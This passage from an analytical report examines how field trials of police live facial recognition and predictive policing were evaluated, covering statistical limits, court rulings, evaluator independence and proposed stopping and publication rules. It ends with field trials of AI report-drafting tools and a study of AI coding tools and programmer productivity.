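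Arrests are easy to count, but police would have made some of them without the cameras. Arrest counts also measure police activity rather than public safety. A force could raise its total by adding more people wanted for minor offences to its watchlist, perhaps without making the streets any safer. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police mainly use live facial recognition to arrest people for theft, not violent crime. A force can at least answer this criticism by publishing arrests by offence.

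### Arrests that would have happened anyway

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met ran 24 operations with fixed cameras on Croydon's high street and made 173 arrests. That total counts every arrest equally, whether or not the person would have been caught anyway. One woman arrested had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so she would probably still be free without the cameras. Officers also arrested a man wanted for a rape committed that November, but detectives were presumably looking for him already and might have found him within weeks.

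To find out how many arrests the cameras added, a force needs a counterfactual arrest rate, the share of wanted people police would have arrested without live facial recognition (LFR). It could measure this by randomly choosing half of a group of wanted people to put on its watchlists, then counting how many in each half were arrested within, say, 90 days, however police found them. The numbers below are invented.

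| | On the watchlist | Left off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested after an alert | 90 | 0 |
| Arrested in other ways | 210 | 260 |
| All arrests | 300 | 260 |

The force would normally report 90 arrests, but LFR added only 40, because police would have made the other 50 within the 90 days anyway. Even with 2,000 people, the estimate is rough, and the true number of extra arrests could be anywhere from almost none to about 80.

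The other 50 arrests may still have some value, because police made them sooner. If the cameras brought each one forward by a month, wanted people spent a total of about 1,500 fewer days at large. The force should therefore record the date of every arrest.

No force could defend leaving a suspected rapist off the list for the sake of an experiment, so this design suits only less serious offences. For more serious ones, the force could compare its results with how quickly it found similar people before it had live facial recognition. That comparison is weaker, because staff may now list the people who are hardest to find.

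LFR also has to be compared with a realistic alternative. Essex Police compares its system to an officer standing on a busy high street with a dossier of 1,000 pictures, but hardly any force would look for people that way. A fairer comparison would be with a team that spends the same number of hours visiting wanted people's last known addresses.

### Does live facial recognition reduce crime?

The Cardiff evaluation of South Wales Police could not quantify any effect on crime. Bland and Verrey examined the same question in their Cambridge report on Essex, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026) says they found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments, and calls live facial recognition ineffective. Essex Police's own summary of the research discusses accuracy and bias at length but doesn't mention the crime result.

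"No noticeable impact" is a weaker finding than "no impact", because a deployment lasts only a few hours and few crimes happen nearby in that time. Suppose a study covers 40 deployments, and the surrounding streets would normally have five crimes during each, or 200 in total. If the study compares these with an equal number of similar periods without the van, the standard error is about √(2/200), or 10%. It would reliably detect a fall of 28% or more, but it would detect a real fall of 10% only about one time in six. Even with unlimited comparison periods, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 20%.

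This kind of study can also miss a lasting effect. The government's evaluation *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* notes that repeated patrols may eventually lower crime on all days, including those without a patrol. Comparing days with and without patrols would then show no difference, even though the patrols worked. The same could happen with a van that visits a town every week.

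The best-known claim that LFR reduces crime comes from Croydon. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower during the pilot than in the same months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls were 21% lower. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force gave no evidence directly linking the second fall to the cameras. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports the Met as saying that LFR "led to" the 10.5% reduction, but in its announcement the force said only that crime fell during the pilot.

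The Met's own figures make a large direct effect on crime unlikely. It switched the cameras on only when officers were there. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests means the cameras ran for about 101 hours, or about 2% of the almost 4,400 hours in the six months. Even if nobody had committed a crime during those hours, that would explain only a small part of the fall, unless the operations covered the hours when much of Croydon's crime takes place.

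Most of the effect would therefore have to have occurred while the cameras were off, which is possible. The Met says 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, so officers may have removed some people who would have offended there again. Others may have started to avoid the high street.

But crime might have fallen without the cameras. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one. The operations brought extra officers as well as cameras. The Met had also used LFR in Croydon before the pilot, so the earlier period may not show what the area was like without it.

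The Met's announcement doesn't compare Croydon's 10.5% fall in crime with changes in similar town centres over the same months, so the fall is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. If crime in those centres also fell by 8%, for example, the pilot could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall.

### No matches at London's railway stations

British Transport Police began its pilot in February 2026 to find people wanted for serious offences. The force said it would evaluate the technology's effectiveness, its impact on public safety and the public's response.

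Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports the results of the trial's first six months. In 18 deployments, the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong. No match led to an arrest. Equipment hire and staff cost £320,786, or about £18,000 per deployment.

A trial with no correct matches has no calculable cost per match, but the rule of three gives a lower limit. The system would probably average fewer than three correct matches in similar trials of this size, so each would cost at least £107,000. A different watchlist or threshold could change that figure.

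*Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout* reports that the force said it had set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people. Its watchlist was also limited to people linked to serious offences. Either choice could explain the lack of matches. The force needs different stations or a different list if few listed people walked past, but a lower threshold or better cameras if the system missed them. Adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras could show how often the system misses listed people.

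During the deployments, officers also made 13 arrests unrelated to a match, including for theft and public order offences. The force rightly left them out of its LFR results. These arrests show that some arrests near a camera result from having more officers there. It is unclear from the Met's announcement whether all 173 arrests in Croydon followed an alert.

British Transport Police said crime had fallen during its live facial recognition operations and attributed this to wider police activity and more officers. The Met, however, presented a similar fall in Croydon, where officers were also out on the street, as a reason to value the cameras. In August, British Transport Police extended its trial until November and expanded it into Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

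### Deterrence with and without the cameras

Police have argued since the first London trials that live facial recognition deters crime as well as helping them catch people. This is plausible because forces put up signs and usually announce deployments in advance, so wanted people can easily stay away. A deployment may therefore keep them out of the area even if the cameras never identify them.

Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, accepts this argument for shops but not for the railway pilot. He told reporters that a shop succeeds if shoplifters stop coming in, but "success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught". He is right about the pilot's stated aim, which was to find serious offenders. The force can't count their absence as a success unless it measured deterrence separately.

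Computer Weekly quotes Yeung and Li's broader point that deterrence is hard to prove even when it seems to be happening.

A force could test deterrence by assigning shifts at random to usual policing, extra officers, or the same number of extra officers with live facial recognition (LFR). The difference in crime between the last two would be the effect of the cameras and the signs. The force should count crime across the whole town to include any that moves elsewhere.

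To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in crime, the trial would need about 1,570 crimes in each of its two conditions. At five crimes per shift, that means about 314 shifts with LFR and 314 with extra officers alone. Croydon had 24 operations, but forces across England and Wales deployed LFR 463 times between January 2024 and late September 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). At that rate, forces that ran the trial together could reach 314 LFR shifts in little more than a year.

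### When patrols create the records

Recorded crime is a poor outcome measure if the tool affects what police record. The Croydon pilot led to 37 arrests for breaches of court-imposed conditions. Without the cameras, police might never have learned of some of these breaches, so an LFR system that works well can increase recorded crime.

With crime prediction, the problem can reinforce itself because the software learns from records created by the patrols it directs. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two districts the crime was recorded in. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the next patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

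Suppose patrols find a crime on 60% of visits to district A and 40% of visits to district B. A sensible system would send about 60% of patrols to A. Both districts start with 50 records, and the table shows roughly what happens on average.

| Patrols so far | Records in A | Records in B | Share of patrols going to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 960 | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 7,100 | 3,200 | 800 | 80% |
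| 50,000 | 25,600 | 3,200 | 89% |

District A's share passes 60% and keeps rising towards 100%. The district gains records because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols to find that crime. The software treats the records from both causes as evidence of crime. With ten patrols a day, A's share would reach 80% in about two years.

If the districts had the same crime rate, any initial imbalance in the records would on average persist. A district with 60 of the first 100 records would keep getting about 60% of the patrols, and the accumulating data would seem to justify that share.

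Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols find, with more discarded from the district that gets more patrols. When A gets 80% of patrols, the system keeps 20% of the crimes found there and 80% of those found in B. For each patrol sent to either district, A then gains an average of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 records and B gains 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064. This three-to-two ratio matches the real crime rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

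The model makes the strong assumption that police learn about crime only by patrolling. Ensign and colleagues find that the feedback loop weakens but doesn't disappear when residents also report crimes. The danger is therefore greater for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the earthquake-style algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and compared the areas it selected with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread across most of the city, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated in a few largely non-white and poorer neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent police back to those neighbourhoods, and Black residents would have faced its patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that patrols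 would raise recorded crime by 20% in the selected squares, the algorithm came to rate those squares as even riskier.

No officer followed these forecasts, so the study shows what the algorithm could do with such data rather than what it did in a real city. A survey of drug use is also an imperfect check on police records, since police may be responding to complaints about street dealing. Still, differences in dealing alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

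### The Los Angeles test of biased arrests

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) looked for bias in arrests from the Los Angeles patrol trial. Each racial and ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between days when patrols followed the algorithm's predictions and days when they followed the analyst's. Police made more arrests in the squares the algorithm chose, but the arrest rate was no higher after the researchers accounted for the higher crime rate there.

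This randomized trial provides better evidence of what happened when officers switched maps than a simulation would. Brantingham and Mohler had founded the company that sold the software, but random assignment limits how much that could have affected the comparison.

The researchers acknowledge that the trial could not show whether the arrests were fair to begin with. If both maps sent officers to the same over-policed streets, arrests would be equally biased on both kinds of day and the trial would show no difference.

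The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts worked from the same crime records, so any extra crimes officers recorded on days when they used the algorithm's map could influence both maps later. To detect a loop, researchers would have to use the algorithm in some districts and not in others for a year or more, and keep separate data for each. The forecasts covered burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so any loop would probably have been weak.

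A statistically non-significant result has the same limits here as in tests of facial recognition. With 500 arrests on each kind of day, for example, a trial could reliably detect a change in a group's share from 50% to 59%, but not from 50% to 53%. Arrest counts also leave out people whom officers stopped and let go.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by using outcomes that patrols don't create, such as burglaries reported by victims or hospital treatment for assault. Victims' reporting can also change with their trust in the police, so a survey that asks residents about crimes they didn't report is a useful check.

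### A ledger for the trial

A police force has to count costs and harms as carefully as benefits, and start recording them before the first deployment. The ledger below is for a live facial recognition (LFR) trial.

| What to count | How to measure it | A likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful stops | After every stop, record whether it was the right person, whether police still wanted them, how long it took, and the person's age and ethnicity | Counting only wrongful arrests |
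| People scanned | Take the software's count of faces, then check a sample of video by hand for people who passed more than once | Treating faces as people |
| Officer hours | Record time for everyone involved, including those who prepare the watchlist and process arrests | Counting only the crew at the van |
| Avoidance of public places | Count pedestrians near the cameras and on other routes, on days with and without LFR, and survey residents | Taking a normal-sized crowd as proof that nobody stayed away |

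The Met says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false LFR alert, but a stop can do harm without an arrest, as it did to the 14-year-old in Romford. An evaluation should also count stops of correctly identified people. The 118 "positive interventions" in Essex Police's 16 recent deployments led to 44 arrests and 49 other disposals. The remaining 25 seem to have ended without further action. Some may have been useful checks on people under court orders, and others may have been stops of people police no longer needed to find.

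The number of faces scanned is the best available measure of how many people lose some privacy. Those 16 Essex deployments scanned about 281,000 faces, or 6,400 for each arrest. Croydon scanned about 2,700 per arrest, and the rail trial scanned over 500,000 faces without an arrest. Whether an arrest justifies 6,400 scans depends partly on the offence. Arresting a rape suspect may justify that many even if arresting a shoplifter does not, so an average across all arrests is of limited use.

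A force should compare the officer hours it used with the arrests that LFR added. If a deployment takes 100 officer hours and produces four arrests, each arrest seems to take 25 hours. If only 40 in 90 such arrests were extra, as in the earlier example, each extra arrest took about 56 hours. The force can compare that figure with what a team visiting addresses would achieve.

Avoidance is the hardest item to measure. Suppose a street has about 20,000 pedestrians a day, and that number normally varies by about 10%. With 20 camera days and 20 ordinary days, the smallest drop the force could reliably detect would be about 9%, or 1,800 people a day. It would miss a few hundred people who stayed away from a protest, a clinic or a mosque, though their absence might matter more than that of shoppers who went elsewhere.

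Opinion polls don't fill this gap. Jaffer reports an Opinium poll in which 70% of Londoners supported police use of facial recognition, while two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly. Neither figure measures whether people changed their route. A force could instead ask people who live or work nearby where they went last week, and include enough people from the groups most likely to avoid the police.

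The rail force promises alternative routes for anyone who doesn't want to enter the recognition zone, so it could count how many people take them on days with and without cameras. It would still have to ask a sample of those people why they did, because some will have taken the route that was quickest to their platform.

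## Protecting the public, keeping evaluators independent and deciding what follows

Some pedestrians take another route because they don't want to take part in a trial. Researchers would accept that refusal, but some officers in London treated avoiding the trial as grounds to stop someone.

### When avoiding a camera looks suspicious

Fussey and Murray argue that consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative and can refuse without penalty. The London trials often failed on each count. On the first morning in Soho, the van was unmarked, and pedestrians walked through the cameras' view before they reached a sign. At the other deployments, they had a few seconds between the sign and the cameras. In Romford they could avoid the cameras by crossing the street, but in Stratford the shortest free detour took an extra 18 minutes on foot.

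Whether people risked being stopped for avoiding the cameras depended on how officers were briefed. In Stratford, officers were told that turning round was not in itself suspicious. In Soho, they were told to consider stopping people who seemed to avoid the cameras on purpose. The Romford briefings put more weight on officers' discretion.

On the first day in Romford, officers made eight arrests. Only two followed alerts from the cameras on the van, while four were of people who had avoided those cameras. One of the four had hidden their face with a hood, and a handheld device then matched them to someone wanted for a serious offence. The other three were arrested for drug offences. Officers also fined a man £90 for a public order offence after a confrontation that began when he avoided the camera.

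The first of those arrests shows why police don't want to ignore people who avoid the cameras. But nobody can tell how good a clue avoidance is without a count of the people officers stopped for it and then let go. If officers stopped 50 people for avoiding the cameras to make four arrests, avoidance was a poor clue.

The London Policing Ethics Panel told the Met that trials resembling field research should follow research ethics. That means getting consent or having a compelling reason not to, and such a reason generally exists only if the research is in the interests of each person involved. Hardly any street trial could meet this standard, since most passers-by gain little from having their faces scanned. The government's Surveillance Camera Code sets a different standard, the informed consent of "the community". A favourable opinion poll might count as community consent, but it would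 not let individuals refuse.

A force can still keep most of the benefit of consent. It can measure accuracy with volunteers and mark a route around the cameras for everyone else. It can also tell officers in writing that avoiding the cameras is not enough to justify a stop, and have them record every stop of anyone who avoided them.

### What the courts decided

Since a force can't get consent from everyone in a crowd, the public's protection depends mainly on the law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after he passed its cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and outside an arms fair in 2018. He lost in the High Court but won on three of five grounds on appeal. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) gives these findings against the force:

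- Its rules left officers too much discretion over where to use LFR and whom to put on a watchlist. The interference with Bridges's private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires.
- Its data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life.
- It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. This breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups.

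Bridges lost on proportionality, because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. His remaining ground concerned a policy document that the law did not yet require when he passed the cameras. The judges did not ban LFR or find that the software was biased.

The third finding matters most to anyone designing a trial. A police officer reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false, and concluded that there was no sign of bias because about 98% of the people in each group were white. But the Court of Appeal explained in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that he didn't know the make-up of the crowd that had passed without an alert.

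About three of the 208 false alerts (1.5%) were for people from other ethnic groups. Whether they faced a higher risk of a false alert than white people depends on their share of passers-by, which can't be worked out from the alerts alone. If they made up 1.5% of passers-by, their risk was the same. If they made up 0.5%, it was about three times as high, and at 6% it was about a quarter as high.

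The force could not have looked up the missing figure, because the system deletes the data of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert. This protects privacy but makes it impossible to measure bias from the records of a deployment. The judges accepted this but said the software still had to be tested. Researchers can test it on volunteers who agree to have their age, sex and ethnicity recorded.

The judges also rejected several substitutes for a test. The vendor, NEC, had given assurances about the faces it used to train the software but wouldn't release the details. The judges called NEC's refusal understandable, but said a force can't meet its own duty by relying on a company's confidential data. They also said it wasn't enough for an officer to check each alert, because people make mistakes too. They added that calling the project a trial did not weaken the duty, and that it was "all the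 more important" to gather the information before or during a trial.

The duty concerns the process, not the result. A force does not break the duty by testing its software and finding a gap between groups, but it has to take the gap seriously when it decides what to do.

The second case began in February 2024, when the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, whom police suspected of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted the match but still made Thompson prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch took the Met to court. According to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the Met published a new policy that September and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The remaining claim concerned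 only the new policy.

The High Court upheld the policy in April 2026. The policy allows LFR at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security at places such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires authorisation for each deployment. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) contrasts this chain of command with the "hunch" of an individual officer.

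| Question | Bridges (2020) | Thompson and Carlo (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Were the force's rules clear enough? | No, in South Wales | Yes, in the Met's 2024 policy |
| Was the use of LFR proportionate? | Yes, in its effect on Bridges | Not raised |
| Had the force done enough to check for bias? | No | Not raised |
| Is the software biased? | Not decided | Not decided |
| Is LFR a good way to police? | Not decided | Not decided |

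Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, called the 2026 ruling legally defensible but "frustrating" in an interview for *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026). He asked where campaigners could raise their wider concerns if not in court. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) attributes the questions the ruling left unanswered to how narrowly the claimants framed their challenge. That seems right, since they chose not to contest proportionality or rely on the equality duty.

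The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how effective LFR was and how widely the policy would let police use it, because the reports didn't help settle the legal question. A force therefore can't cite the ruling as evidence that its system works.

### Europe's rules for testing in real conditions

British courts have dealt with police trials after the event, whereas the EU's AI Act requires approval beforehand. Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems that are not yet on the market or in service. A national market surveillance authority must approve the test and its written plan. Yeung and Li point out that the Act leaves the European Commission to specify what the plan must contain, and they want those requirements to include sound evidence as well as legal and ethical safeguards.

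A test under Article 60 can normally last six months and can be extended by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and be free to withdraw, and the testers must be able to reverse or disregard what the system recommends. Police may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case the test must have no negative effect on the participants, and the testers must delete the participants' personal data afterwards.

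That exception could cover shadow running, where nobody acts on the alerts, but it could hardly cover a trial like London's, in which officers stopped at least 14 people because of wrong matches. The Act's separate ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places also still applies. The duty to delete data would recreate the problem in Bridges unless evaluators first calculate error rates for each group.

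The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 60 would begin to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 60, so anyone planning a test has to check the two dates separately. Neither Article 60 nor those duties apply to police in Britain.

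### Who paid for the evaluations and who controlled them

An evaluator can work within the law and still depend on the police for money, data or permission to publish. The main British evaluations differed on all three.

| Evaluation | Who paid or commissioned it | Access | Control of the text | Who published it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London observation study (2019) | The Economic and Social Research Council, through a university project | Six deployments, briefings, planning meetings and documents | The researchers, after the Met had a chance to correct facts | The researchers |
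| Met and NPL report (2020) | Unclear | The Met's own trial data | The Met had a say as joint publisher | The Met and NPL |
| Cardiff evaluation (2018) | Unclear | Deployments and operators' logs, but not the full watchlist criteria | Unclear | Cardiff University |
| Essex Police studies (2026) | Essex Police, with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council | Live deployments for Cambridge, recorded video for NPL | Unclear | Cambridge's researchers and, for NPL, a police science body |

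The London observation study had the clearest safeguards, although Police Professional reported that the Met had commissioned it. Fussey and Murray say their funding came from outside the force. Both accounts could be true, since a force can invite researchers without paying them.

The Met refused none of Fussey and Murray's requests to speak to its staff, but their research began only after the fourth deployment, so they couldn't examine in detail why the force had decided to hold a trial. They also agreed on the statistics with the people who wrote the Met's own technical review. This was a sensible precaution, because the two sides could later argue about what the figures meant without disputing the figures themselves.

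The Met also received a draft so that it could correct factual errors and reply, but it chose not to reply. When the report came out in July 2019, Duncan Ball, a senior Met officer, criticised its tone as "negative and unbalanced". Readers can't check a complaint about tone, but the Met could have used a reply to name the passages it thought unfair, and the researchers could have answered.

Some police-funded studies reported unfavourable results. Essex Police helped commission the Cambridge study, which found that the force's system missed about half of the people it should have recognised. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 study, which used Home Office funding awarded to the Met, reported an imbalance against Black participants at lower thresholds. In Los Angeles, researchers with a stake in the software's vendor published enough detail for outsiders to challenge their best-known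 figure. Four or five studies are too few to show that funding has no influence, but the right to see the data and publish the results probably matters more than who funds the work.

The timing of publication also matters. Minutes from ecda show that Essex Police discussed the results of both studies with its ethics committee on 20 November 2025, but the public didn't see them until March 2026. In between, the Home Office, which had helped commission the studies, held a ten-week public consultation on how to regulate police facial recognition. Respondents had no access to the most relevant new evidence.

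A person's independence can also change when they change jobs. As the government's Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Tony Porter told Fussey and Murray that the unclear scope of police pilots had undermined trust in them. He is now chief privacy officer of Corsight, which supplies the software in Essex, and the company's announcement of the restart there includes his praise for careful deployment. His new job is no reason to doubt what he said as a regulator, but he gave the recent praise as an employee of the vendor.

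### London went ahead

The Met's own tests suggested that the system would identify 70% of wanted people. Fussey and Murray counted only eight confirmed matches in 42 alerts and thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. The Met had both sets of findings by January 2020, but it had never said which evidence would decide what followed the trials.

The force announced that it would start using LFR operationally within a month. In the BBC's *Met Police to deploy facial recognition cameras*, Assistant Commissioner Nick Ephgrave justified the decision by saying that police had a duty to use new technology to keep people safe and that research showed public support. The Met also called the technology "tried-and-tested" in the private sector, which is an odd argument because the force had itself spent about two and a half years testing it on the street.

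According to the BBC, the Met also believed that the High Court's ruling against Bridges gave it some legal cover. His appeal was already under way, and he won it seven months later. The appeal judgment concerned South Wales, not London, but by waiting for it the Met would have learned what its own policy needed to contain.

The ethics panel had also set conditions. It wanted the Met to publish its view of the legal basis before any further trials and to explain how it would decide where and when to use LFR, according to MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology*. In the Mayor of London's announcement of the panel's report, the Met promised to carry out all the recommendations by the end of July. When the Met began using LFR operationally on 11 February 2020, the Green politician Siân Berry said the force was going ahead without meeting the panel's conditions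 (the London Assembly's *Met facial going live today 'yet another infringement of basic rights'* (2020)), but nobody outside the Met had the power to settle that disagreement beforehand.

### Essex paused and restarted

Essex Police, by contrast, stopped its deployments after receiving Cambridge's unfavourable findings, asked Corsight to improve the software and waited for NPL's results, which arrived three months later. Its last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025.

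The force did not announce the pause. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that it became public through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Biometric Update says the force paused for the audit, but this is less convincing than the force's own account, because the cameras had already been off for more than two months when the audit took place in November.

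Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against a threshold below 50 unless the need was exceptional. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would then miss more dangerous offenders. The ethics committee told the force not to ignore either study and suggested a plan for regular testing. It also wanted officers to learn enough about the technology to question it.

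Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026 at the old threshold of 55. It explains that NPL had found the system equitable at that setting, that Corsight had reduced the disparity, and that the force's review of its past deployments showed no disparity after an alert. The force says it has not favoured one report over the other, but it kept the setting that NPL's results supported rather than the lower one Cambridge had recommended.

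Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the episode a "fiasco" and said police should not use untested or potentially biased AI on the street. The force deserves more credit than that, because it paid for a test that could embarrass it and acted on the result. The restart is the weak point, because Corsight's assurance that it has reduced the disparity is the kind of evidence the judges in Bridges found insufficient. If the company changed the software after both tests, neither study describes the version now in use. Repeating Cambridge's test on the new version would have shown whether the gap had closed.

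### A stopping rule

Police already have one numerical limit on false alerts. South Wales Police's procedures said in 2018 that there should be no more than one per 1,000 faces, and Essex Police describes the same figure as a national requirement. The limit is almost useless as a stopping rule because it is so high. It would have allowed Western Australia's police about 1,380 false alerts in a trial that produced only 292 alerts in total.

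A better limit is on how often officers stop the wrong person. Suppose a force won't accept a system that leads officers to the wrong person more than half the time. It then needs to know how many wrong stops would be too many to be explained by chance. If exactly half of all stops are wrong in the long run, the chance that the first five are all wrong is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The same calculation gives limits for later checks.

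| Stops so far | Pause if at least this many were wrong | Chance of this if half of all stops are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 9 | 1% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% |

Each check is another opportunity to pause by mistake, so the chances add up, but to no more than about 6%.

In London, this rule would have paused the trial after Stratford, where officers stopped five people and were wrong every time. The pause would have caused little disruption because the next deployment was almost five months later, which left plenty of time to find out why officers were accepting every alert.

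The rule is lenient, however. A system that is wrong 70% of the time would have slightly less than a 50% chance of triggering a pause within 20 stops. A force therefore needs a stricter rule for permanent use, one that requires the trial to show that the system is good enough, not just fail to show that it is bad. If the Met had required most stops to be correct, it could not have gone ahead in January 2020, because officers had confirmed only ten matches in 27 attempts.

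Essex had few wrong stops, so its rule would have to deal with differences between groups. For example:

- **Pause** if a test finds a statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points in recognition rates between groups named in advance.
- **Restart** only after testing the version that officers will use, under local conditions, and only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within five points.
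- **If two tests disagree,** act on the less favourable one until somebody explains the difference.

Cambridge's ten-point gap between Black and white participants would have triggered the pause. NPL's result would not have ended the pause, because the interval extended to 6.7 points and the video came from London and Cardiff. The force would have needed a new test, with roughly 220 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing if there was no real gap and recognition rates varied as much as in NPL's data.

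A longer pause can mean fewer arrests. Essex Police has made 57 arrests in 22 deployments since the restart, although it would have made some of them anyway. The gap also meant that the system was better at finding Black people on the watchlist, which is a different harm from stopping innocent people. A force might reasonably choose a wider margin, or keep the cameras running while it investigates. But it should choose before it sees the results, and give someone outside the project team the power to order a pause.

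### A publication rule

The Biometrics Commissioner wrote in 2018 that police trials could be justified if they were carefully designed to fill gaps in knowledge and the results were published and externally peer reviewed. A force can turn this into dates that it can't move later:

- Before the first deployment, the force publishes the trial's question, its limits for pausing and for permanent use, and the evaluators' funding and editing terms.
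- Once the evaluators deliver their report, the force has 30 days to correct facts and write a reply, which appears with the report. It can't change the conclusions.
- The evaluators publish within 60 days of delivery, whatever they found. They may leave out details that would help someone evade the police.
- The force announces any pause, restart or change of software within a week and gives the reason.
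- It makes no decision on permanent use until every report has been public for at least 30 days.

In London, the Met would have had to put its objections to Fussey and Murray's report in writing, next to the findings it disputed. In Essex, both studies would have been public by 19 January 2026, while the Home Office's consultation was still open. Essex Police would also have told residents about the pause within a week.

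## What field trials of language models and agents have found

Since 2024, researchers have run field trials of language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Police officers, programmers and clinicians used the models in their ordinary work. Several problems from the police pilots came up again, sometimes in a different form.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, a product of the American police supplier Axon, turns the sound from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer has to check and complete. Axon advertised that it cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

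Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether the tool saved officers time on reports in Manchester, New Hampshire. They gave it to 42 of 85 volunteer patrol officers, chosen at random, while the other 43 wrote reports as usual. The police records system logged when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and found no significant time saving.

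The strength of this evidence depends on the analysis. The researchers expected report times to have a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but it was about 520, presumably because some officers left reports open while they did other things. The main analysis estimates a saving of 30 minutes per report, but this variation makes the range too wide to be useful, from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. A second analysis, on a logarithmic scale that limits the influence of extreme cases, estimates a saving of 2%, with a range from about 20% faster to 20% slower, which puts a saving of 82% far outside the range.

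The tool may still have sped up part of the job, but a chief who wants officers back on patrol needs to know its effect on total report time. Besides writing the narrative, officers have to fill in separate entries for every witness and item of evidence, which Draft One doesn't do. If the narrative takes a fifth of the total time, cutting it by 82% would shorten the whole report by only 16%, and the trial couldn't rule out a reduction that small.

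The main text doesn't give the share of reports that officers in the AI group drafted with the tool, so the result measures the effect of offering Draft One along with a 17-minute training video. Techdirt reports that officers lost time removing irrelevant details, correcting errors and adding facts the draft had missed. Most of the officers nevertheless believed the tool had made them faster, so relying on a survey would have led to the wrong conclusion. The result also applies to a 2024 version built on GPT-4, and a better model's drafts might need less editing.

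Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial and did not keep the tool. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved, according to the digital rights group EFF.

The Yale Herald (2025) reported that 15 to 30 New Haven police officers would use Draft One for the first six months, and only for minor cases such as bar fights and petty shoplifting. This is a cautious start, but it has the same weakness as putting a camera van only at the best sites. The results would show little about how well the tool drafts reports on serious violence, where an error could matter much more.

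In a later study of report quality, described by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, researchers gave 92 senior officers 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at picking out the AI drafts. Reviewers can therefore compare the quality of the reports without knowing which ones AI drafted, much as the officers in Los Angeles didn't know whose map they were following. But checking whether the reports match what happened would require comparing them with the video.

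### Programmers who didn't want to work without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time.

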